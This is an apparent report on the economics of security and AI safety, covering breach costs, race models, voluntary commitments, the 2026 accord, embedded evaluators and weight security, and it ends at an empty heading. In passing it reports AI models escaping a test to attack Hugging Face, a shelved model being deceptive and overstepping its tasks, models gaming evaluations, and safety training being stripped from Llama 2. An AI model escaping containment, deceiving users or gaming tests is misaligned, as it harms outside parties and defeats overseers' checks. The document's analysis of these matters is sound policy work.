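Software companies had commercial reasons to leave security until later. A company that wants its operating system to dominate has to attract other firms to write programs for it, and strict security makes those programs harder to write. Customers reward new features and early release, and they cannot tell secure software from insecure software, the same problem Akerlof described in the market for used cars. Publicizing flaws changed this somewhat. Anderson and Moore cite research by Arora and colleagues, who found that vendors fixed flaws faster when outsiders published them. Attacks increased after publication, but the number of reported flaws declined over time.

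### What a breach costs the company

Gordon and colleagues interviewed senior executives who set security budgets. The executives said they gave little if any weight to losses that fell on others, as the theory predicts. Security accounted for 3% to 12% of their information technology budgets. The researchers also reconstructed major breaches at Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase. Companies raised their security spending sharply and immediately after a breach, and often replaced senior executives. Annual profits often fell, but the long-term effect on measures such as share prices was usually insignificant.

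The largest body of cost data from that period supports the same conclusion. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, analysed about 12,000 cyber incidents from a commercial database. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), a typical breach cost a company about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue. Romanosky compared this with fraud, which may cost businesses 5% of their revenue (Carrier Management, 2016). The security writer Bruce Schneier concluded in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches.

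Other estimates are much higher. Insurance Journal (2016) compared Romanosky's results with a Ponemon Institute survey that put the cost of a breach at $3.5 million and a study of insurance claims that averaged $673,767. Much of the difference may come from a few very large losses, which raise the average but hardly affect the typical case. Cyentia's *IRIS 2022* (2022) found a typical cost of $266,000, while the top 5% of losses reached $52 million and the largest was $12 billion. A thousand breaches at $200,000 each would cost a sixtieth as much as that one event. A company that plans around the typical breach could therefore badly underestimate its expected loss, even if it counts only the harm to itself.

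Romanosky's figures cover what companies themselves pay after a breach, including investigations, customer notices, credit monitoring and lawsuits. They support the claim that L, the loss from a breach, is often small for the firm. Showing that firms spend too little would also require measuring the losses to everyone else and how many breaches extra spending would prevent.

### What happened when companies had to tell

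Governments can try to raise a firm's own loss from a breach closer to society's loss. Between 2003 and 2018, all fifty US states passed laws that require organisations to notify people when a breach exposes their data (Kesari, 2024). The firm pays for letters and call centres, and it may lose customers and investors. The people it notifies can also protect themselves by closing accounts or freezing their credit.

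States adopted breach disclosure laws at different times, so researchers could compare how identity theft changed in states with a law and states without one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) makes this comparison using complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, counted for each state in six-month periods. It allows for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. The number of reported breaches would have been a misleading measure, because the laws caused firms to report breaches they would earlier have kept quiet.

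They estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average, a small but real benefit for a fairly light rule. By their account, breaches caused at most about a third of the identity thefts whose origin was known. If breaches caused a third of all identity theft, the laws would have reduced the total by only about 2%. The estimate rests on victims' own reports, and many victims never learn how a thief got their details. An earlier version of the analysis, described in iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*, found no statistically significant effect.

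The 6% also does not show whether companies improved their security, because victims who froze their credit could account for some or all of it. Romanosky and colleagues cite one study in which a company's share price fell 0.6% on the day it disclosed a privacy breach and soon recovered, and another in which breached firms' sales grew faster than those of comparable firms.

Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether customers left Home Depot after a data breach. In 2014 thieves took 56 million card numbers from the company, the largest American home improvement chain, which seems to have learned of the theft only when a journalist revealed it. The researchers obtained debit card sales at 302 stores over 20 weeks. They compared the 188 stores that had a Lowe's, a rival chain, within three miles with the 114 that did not, because angry customers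 could switch most easily where a Lowe's was close. They found no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost business after the news, and they concluded that notification laws may be ineffective.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The estimated effect on sales is close to zero, but the margin of error includes a fall of about 16%. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss any loss of customers that was equal across both groups of stores. American banks generally cover card fraud, so many Home Depot customers may have lost little and had little reason to shop elsewhere. Hydari and colleagues also cite a study by Janakiraman and colleagues of another retailer, where customers spent less through the breached sales channel. Many moved to the retailer's other channel, and the effect faded with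 time.

Together, these studies suggest that disclosure helps people protect themselves more reliably than it leads them to punish the firm. A law that relies on customers to punish the firm will have the least effect where they have no good alternative or where someone else covers the loss.

### Has anyone measured the failure?

Sceptics of regulation reply that economists have described a market failure without demonstrating one. *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (Dourado 2012), a Mercatus Center working paper, argues that an externality alone does not establish a market failure. The economist Steven Cheung asked farmers about bees that pollinate a neighbour's orchard, which textbooks had long cited as an unpaid benefit, and found that farmers routinely paid beekeepers for the service. An outside observer may see a spillover but miss the contract, custom or merger that already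 deals with it.

Dourado's more original point is that a bank or power company already has good reason to take the most important precautions, because it would lose enormous sums in a serious attack. Those precautions also protect the public, which may gain little from whatever further security the company declines to buy. In that case the externality is large in total, but a regulator has nothing left to correct. Dourado notes that critics seldom name specific, worthwhile precautions that infrastructure companies neglect, and asks what a regulator would require if nobody can name them.

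In Gordon and Loeb's formula this never happens, because every extra dollar reduces the risk to outsiders a little further. But the formula assumes this smooth decline, so it cannot refute Dourado. Actual incidents are better evidence. *Understanding Cyber Market Failures* (Healey, Kaplan and McNeill, 2025) describes the Mirai attack of 2016, in which teenage hackers took over hundreds of thousands of webcams and similar devices to disrupt large parts of the internet in North America. Owners could have prevented many of the infections by changing default passwords, and manufacturers could have built in better security. In 2021 criminals disabled Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier. Healey and colleagues judge that its security was insufficient. The resulting shortage affected millions of people, many of whom had never been its customers.

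The sceptics' evidence also has gaps. Dourado cites surveys in which executives call security a priority and report growing budgets, but a budget can grow and still be too small. Dourado also cites an estimate from 2000 that companies earned a lower return on security than on other technology, which would suggest that they overspent. But a return that counts only the company's own savings leaves out what others gain from its security.

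Even when a firm spends too little on security, a rule can make it less secure. Gordon and colleagues show that this happens when the firm's security budget is fixed, the firm already divides the money well, and the rule requires it to buy particular protections. Such rules help when they increase the budget or correct a poor division of it, but to correct the division, officials must know more than the firm does.

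Governments have often intervened without settling whether market failures cause firms to spend too little on security. The 2003 US cybersecurity strategy justified intervention where market failures led to underinvestment, though Garcia and Horowitz pointed to a lack of evidence or theory that they did. Twenty years later the Biden administration again declared that the market had failed, and Healey and colleagues still describe the research on such failures as thin and mostly anecdotal. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and reports that their founders acted on a belief that market forces were insufficient. Healey and colleagues want regulators to state which failure a new rule addresses and show that it exists, and they ask for similar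 care from officials who repeal rules.

The interviews are the most direct evidence of underinvestment, because the executives who set the budgets said they hardly considered people outside the firm. Their answers and the low cost of a typical breach make it likely that firms spend less on security than would be best for society, but nobody has measured how much less.

### How far the comparison reaches AI

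Part of the theory of cybersecurity spending applies to AI almost unchanged. Tsoy points out that the equation for chatbot accidents in the travel agency model has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's equations for breaches, although the reasons for choosing it differ. In both models, a company stops spending when another dollar would reduce its own losses by less than a dollar. A developer whose model helps a criminal defraud strangers is in much the same position as a retailer that loses other people's card numbers, because other people bear much of the loss.

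In some cases, one firm's AI risk also depends on other firms' precautions. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's risk depended on how well another company contained its models. Frontier developers should find it easier to coordinate than the owners of millions of webcams, because there are few of them. But Kunreuther and Heal's hopeful case, where a credible promise is enough, requires each firm to gain from protecting itself once the others are protected. If an accident would harm only people outside the industry, each developer would still save money by breaking its promise to be careful. Developers' interests would be closer to those of outsiders if a disaster would lead governments to restrict every developer.

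The comparison may make the market look worse than it is for model weights. Home Depot lost card numbers that mattered mainly to its customers and their banks. A developer's weights are among the most valuable things it owns, so it has a stronger motive to guard them than most companies had to guard personal data. But that motive reflects only the developer's own share of the harm from a theft, and it doesn't protect the public from a model that the developer itself releases.

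The models fit rare, severe accidents worst. The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model knows v and L, and Romanosky had 12,000 incidents from which to estimate typical costs, but no such data exist for AI catastrophes. Nobody knows whether spending on preventing them has diminishing returns, as the formula assumes. Some safety research might achieve little until it solves a hard problem, in which case the 37% rule need not hold. A developer also cannot lose more than it is worth, however much harm it causes others.

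Companies have learned about cybersecurity largely by suffering breaches. Gordon and colleagues describe a wait-and-see approach, in which a firm delays spending until a breach shows how much protection it needs. This can be reasonable for a retailer, since banks can replace stolen cards and the firm can repair its systems before the next attack. But an AI developer cannot recall model weights once someone has copied them, and an accident on the scale of Trout's worst examples could do most of its damage before the developer had any reason to raise its budget.

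## Competition between developers, voluntary promises and outside assessors

In Gordon and Loeb's model, precautions cost a firm only money. A frontier developer that spends three extra months on testing may also lose its lead to a rival that tests less, and lose some of the customers and investors whose money would have paid for the testing. Competition can therefore push every developer to take less care than it would without rivals, even if all of them fear the result.

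### How a race lowers care

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a contest to build the first very powerful AI system. It works as follows:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first.
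- The winner's system works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team.
- If the system works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Differences in skill mostly decide the race when µ is large, but when µ is small the teams are so close that a little corner-cutting can decide it.

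Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal:

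s = µ/(en)

Teams choose complete safety if µ is at least en. When µ is 2 and e is 1, two teams take no risk, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster.

The results change if all capabilities are public. The leader then has to worry about the runner-up, which can overtake it only by cutting safety further. That stops being worthwhile for the runner-up once the leader's safety level is no higher than the gap between their capabilities divided by e. If e is 1 and the gap is 0.3, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. The table gives the average chance of disaster under the paper's formulas when µ is 2.

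| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

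In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would if every team had chosen complete safety, so cutting corners only adds risk. The danger also doesn't depend on teams ignoring harm to outsiders, because the teams lose everything they hoped to gain if there is a disaster. If outsiders bore part of the loss, as they would in practice, the teams would take even less care.

Frontier developers know a good deal about one another because they release their models and publish test scores. The model implies that secrecy about capabilities could make a race safer, though Armstrong and colleagues concede that it could also make agreements harder to reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is about rival states, lists secrecy among the harms of racing because it hampers public debate about the risks. But a developer can publish its safety practices without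 revealing how close it is to the next breakthrough, and the model gives no reason to think this kind of openness is dangerous.

The model assumes one finish line and one big prize. AI companies may instead face a race that never ends, and late entrants to a market sometimes do better than the first. Gertz and Kilcrease observed that a free AI model of comparable performance usually follows a leading one within months. That makes finishing first less valuable, but it also keeps the leaders close together, and the race model predicts that they take the most risk when they are close. The race model also treats all safety work as a delay, but reliability that business customers will pay for helps a developer compete. The race should therefore do the most damage to precautions that no customer asks for.

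### When cooperation can last

Rivals could escape the race by agreeing on a minimum level of care. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, ask when a company would keep such an agreement. That depends on four payoffs and on p, the probability the company assigns to its rival being careful. The figures here are invented.

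| | The rival is careful | The rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **The company is careful** | a = 10 | b = 0 |
| **The company cuts corners** | c = 12 | d = 4 |

Care is the better choice when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

With these figures, being careful is never the company's better choice, however much it trusts its rival, because cutting corners gains it 2 if the rival is careful and 4 if the rival cuts corners too. If customers punished a company caught cutting corners while its rival was careful, and c fell to 8 as a result, the company would be careful once it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would be. If being left behind also did less harm, and b rose to 2, it would need to be only a little over half sure. With the original payoffs, a fine of 5 for cutting corners would make care the better choice whatever the rival did.

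Trust is enough only for some payoffs, as with Kunreuther and Heal's airlines, but outside pressure can change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues think drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, lawsuits and customers have made failures expensive. Repeated dealings help too, since a company that cheats can expect retaliation later, but close competition makes cheating more tempting.

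The American nuclear power industry and the chemical industry have both run schemes to regulate themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects American nuclear plants, and observers generally rate it above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One likely reason is that the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose penalties. Two industries are a small sample, and nuclear operators also have an unusually strong shared interest in safety, because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them.

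### The record of earlier promises

AI companies have made several rounds of voluntary promises. Fifteen agreed to eight commitments with the White House in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 specific actions and looked for public evidence that each company had taken them by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-action pairs as 1 or 0. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

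The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%, while Apple came last at 13%. Scores for individual actions varied even more:

| Promised action | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report unsuitable uses | 15 |
| Share information on risks with other companies | 9 |
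| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test for all the listed types of risk | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies scored highest on promises that matched their commercial interest, such as reporting what their models can do. These reports also serve as advertising, and Wang and colleagues remark that the market clearly rewards them. Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven companies at zero.

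A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and some companies may have good reason to keep security measures private. Other scores overstate what companies did. Watermarking averaged 92% partly because companies that made no images or audio received full marks. A more basic limitation is that the study cannot show how much of the work resulted from the promises, since companies might have done it anyway. The White House set up no system to check, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they changed.

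In another round of promises, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, twenty companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model whose severe risks they could not bring below a set threshold. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had not published a framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, many taken from older industries such as aviation. The scores were low, and much of the wording was too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to judge afterwards whether it had kept its word.

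A company can also rewrite a promise. *Silent Revision* (2026) describes a method for detecting unannounced changes to developers' safety frameworks. Researchers record each sentence in which a company makes a commitment, whether strong ("will", "must") or weak ("may", "consider"), and sort the sentences by subject, such as when the company must test a model and what it must do if the model fails. A company that quietly changed "will" to "may" would still fully comply with its framework, but its promise would be weaker.

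### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later White House statements. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in 2023, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

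1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and oversees the repairs.

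The layers of review correct part of what went wrong in 2023 by assigning people inside and outside the company to check its work. Their effectiveness depends largely on whom those people report to. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends that internal auditors report directly to the board, so that the managers whose work they examine cannot suppress their findings.

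The accord had no dates at first. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force in December, the companies agreed to the deadlines set out by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
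| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

No date obliges the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

Trump called the voluntary accord with AI developers "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. According to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), Trump said companies would comply because a failure would put their businesses at stake and because they would police one another. The first reason is strong for failures that customers can see and trace. The second requires companies to know what happens inside their rivals. *Super Intelligence Force starts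 work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has since told developers to report incidents, which would help if they comply.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a comment from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path to a self-regulatory standard and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves questions open. Starting with voluntary commitments is reasonable. Wang and colleagues found many gaps in the 2023 promises, but they grant that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and allow practices to converge across countries with different laws. Nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier developer, and a law written now could lock in a poor method. The accord allows for later legislation, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026)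 reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

Auditors have criticised the third layer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. Two companies could both comply even if one had a thorough assessment and the other had a narrow one that left out its main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited assessors, but the accord does ask for an independent auditor without defining independence.

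*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a way to fill this gap. Its assurance levels would show what an audit can and cannot establish. The first level would be a baseline for frontier AI, and the second a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Audits would cover the whole organisation, including its internal use of models, which is where the attack on Hugging Face began. The proposal also depends on things that company promises cannot provide, such as credible oversight of the auditors, many more qualified people and clear rules on liability.

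### Assessors inside the companies

Some developers have let outside researchers work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access much like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced a similar scheme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

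Inside access matters more as models become harder to test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so an outsider who sees only test results may miss a dangerous ability. An assessor with inside access can also read records of how a model behaved in the company's daily work and ask staff what worries them.

METR has already used its access to criticise Anthropic. The company had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer did not intend) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and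 training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Developers can still redact a great deal. When METR estimated in November how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and Armstrong and colleagues' model supports it, but outsiders cannot judge whether a redaction protects the public or the company. Assessors also differ from bank examiners in an important way, because a bank cannot send its examiners away, while a developer that invited assessors in can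 decline to renew the arrangement. Assessors who value their access therefore have some reason to soften their criticism. METR's review shows little sign of this, though these schemes are only weeks old.

### Licensed private verifiers

The verifiers that Hadfield and Freedman propose would need a licence from the state as well as the approval of the company that hires them. An auditor under the accord needs only the company's approval.

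Hadfield and Freedman argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good tests, while companies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. They point to American finance, where FINRA, a private body, regulates thousands of brokerage firms under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. Private fire codes likewise have force because states adopt them into law. Railways, by contrast, standardised their time zones and signals without much help from the state, but every railway gained from using the same clock as its neighbours and had no reason to cheat. Safety testing looks more like finance, because a developer can gain an advantage over its rivals by skipping it.

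Developers would have reasons to submit to verification besides the legal protection in the Ohio bill. Hadfield and Freedman suggest that insurers could charge verified developers less and that large customers could insist on verification. A government could also accept a licence issued by any country in a trusted network, which would help countries too small to run their own scheme.

Competition among verifiers could itself become a race to the bottom. A developer that chooses and pays its verifier has reason to pick an undemanding one, so verifiers may weaken their tests to win customers. Under the proposal, the state can revoke a verifier's licence, but officials must recognise a weak test to use that power well, and the proposal relies on private verifiers because officials lack technical knowledge. Judging the tests would still be easier than writing them, since officials could compare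 several verifiers' results on similar models. Where submission is voluntary, the least careful developers may also stay away. Freedman's organisation, Fathom, promotes the idea, and no AI developer has yet been through such a system.

### Restraint by individual companies

Companies sometimes hold back a model without any agreement requiring it. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

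This is the best recent evidence that a leading developer will give up a release in the middle of a race, but it is weaker evidence that a developer will sacrifice profit for the public. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and businesses would probably have noticed. The decision came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when another failure would have been especially damaging. According to Basu, the New York Times reported a day after the news of the shelving that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The sequence resembles the wait-and-see approach that Gordon and colleagues found in cybersecurity.

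Some developers have tried to build restraint into their ownership structure. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes the arrangements in the company's filing to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though the company can amend it.

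The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI when they allowed it to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important to be that directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Because OpenAI made this promise to law enforcement officials, breaking it should be riskier than breaking a promise to the public.

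Both structures weaken pressure from shareholders, because a board they cannot remove is freer to delay a release that would please them. But the company still needs revenue and large sums of new capital, and investors who dislike its caution can put their money elsewhere. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", while it reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors.

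Freedom from shareholders does not remove the motive to race either. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut corners because they mind losing, whatever the reason. Founders who sincerely believe that their rivals would handle powerful AI badly would mind losing a lot, which the model represents as a high e, and they could take as much risk as founders who wanted only money. Control by a few people also makes safety depend on their judgement. Anthropic's public shareholders will have almost no say if the founders become reckless or more cautious than shareholders would like.

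### Antitrust limits on cooperation

The race models suggest that developers should agree to be careful together. But antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, which makes developers wary of agreeing on safety measures. The law exists because most agreements to restrict competition harm customers. For example, if competing firms agreed to stop cutting prices, they would all earn more, but their customers would pay more.

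*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September. They allege that the companies' leaders entered an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about this question. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may do.

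The experts' position makes sense for some kinds of cooperation. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can agree on safety and still compete in research. A shared test for dangerous abilities, or a warning about a new kind of attack, leaves each company free to build and sell what it likes. But an agreement to delay models restricts output directly, so customers lose something they would have bought. Guidance could reassure companies about shared tests and warnings, but it would probably not protect an agreement to slow down. An exemption wide enough to cover such an agreement could also shelter the leading companies from smaller rivals, or let them hold back cheaper products while claiming to act out of caution. Armstrong and colleagues' suggestion that teams merge to reduce the number of competitors would raise the same concern.

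The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and develop safety standards, but they will have to do so without an exemption. Because of the September suit, their lawyers have a reason to keep the discussion away from the pace of development, where an agreement would help most according to the race models. A legal standard would avoid this problem, because companies can obey the same rule without making an agreement with one another.

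## Protecting model weights from hostile states

A developer has a strong commercial reason to secure its own model weights, and antitrust law does not prevent this because it requires no agreement with rivals. If developers will pay for any protection that also serves the public, they should pay for this one, so weight security is the clearest test of what they will buy for themselves.

### Who loses when a state steals a model

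GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). A thief who copied the weights would avoid that expense and could run such a model for less than half a cent per 750 words. The thief could also remove the safeguards. Jeffrey Ladish, who heads the non-profit Palisade Research and once worked on security at Anthropic, writes in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that Palisade's researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

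Ordinary thieves and rivals threaten the developer as well as the public. A rival that sold a copy of the model would take customers, and a gang that posted the weights online would let anyone run the model without paying. A foreign government might hand the weights to its own country's AI companies, which would eventually compete with the developer. But an intelligence service could keep the model to itself and use it to break into computer systems or design weapons, and the developer would lose no sales. An adversary could also plant backdoors in an AI system for use in a future war, an example Nevo gives in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, and the developer's profits would stay the same in peacetime.

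The company may also escape blame. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that if the public never learns of a theft, the company's reputation doesn't suffer, however much the theft damages national security. Ladish believes that victims never detect most attacks by states, because most names on leaked target lists from the US National Security Agency (NSA) never appear in public reports of breaches. The lists are imperfect evidence, since an agency may fail to break into some of its targets. In Gordon and Loeb's calculation, a firm weighs only its own expected loss, and a secret theft may add almost nothing to that loss.

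### Five levels of protection

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier developers and six government specialists. They sorted attackers by skill and resources, then worked out what it would take to stop each class. From this they built a scale of five security levels, which Ladish explains in plainer terms.

| Level | Attacks that a system at this level can probably withstand |
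|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks, such as ransomware and mass phishing |
| SL3 | Operations by cybercrime syndicates, and insider threats |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A level 3 company should be able to stop a group like Lapsus$, whose young members tricked their way into the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022 and took source code and 71,000 employees' logins. Levels 4 and 5 differ partly in how much the attacker wants the weights. In Ladish's example, level 4 might be enough for a company ranked 400th on China's list of targets. A leading AI developer is probably much nearer the top.

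Even level 5 does not guarantee protection, since it describes a system that someone could "plausibly" claim would stop most of these operations. RAND's experts also sometimes disagreed strongly with one another.

### Where the companies stand

In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. The leaders seem to have moved up only a little since then. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a good reason to be unsure whether the company is slightly above or below level 3, but Anthropic concedes in its own documents that it cannot keep out the best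 state attackers.

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic said that it aimed to protect its more dangerous models against most attackers, with three exceptions:

- state programmes that specifically target the company
- about ten non-state groups with comparable resources
- sophisticated insiders

The last exception is broad, because it covers anyone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A state could bribe or threaten such a person. RAND's level 3 includes protection against insiders, so the exception fits the view of Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, that neither company has fully reached that level. Anthropic published another risk report in August. According to a security blogger's commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company said that no frontier developer could yet meet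 the higher standard.

Anthropic has adopted ten notable controls, including limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, a requirement that a second employee approve access to the weights, and a rule that staff devices run only approved software. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, counts the software rule as a level 4 measure, so the company exceeds level 3 in some areas. But attackers look for the weakest point. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw and obtained a key to its models. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, which was then available only to selected partners. They did not get the weights, but they had far fewer resources than a state.

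OpenAI has published less detail. Its Preparedness Framework calls for extra security for models that reach "Critical" capability, even those used only internally. The essay finds the description of those extra measures vague or missing. In 2025 Google DeepMind's framework recommended roughly level 4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human help, but this was advice to the whole industry and left open whether the company would act alone.

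The most specific public plan is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In the same document, it considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but if this one takes until July, such a system could arrive months before the better protection. Anthropic also does not promise in the roadmap that the improvements will stop a state.

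Developers are still paying for some protection against spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. The market has paid for a good deal of security work, but not enough to withstand the attackers that matter most to the public.

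### What stronger protection would cost

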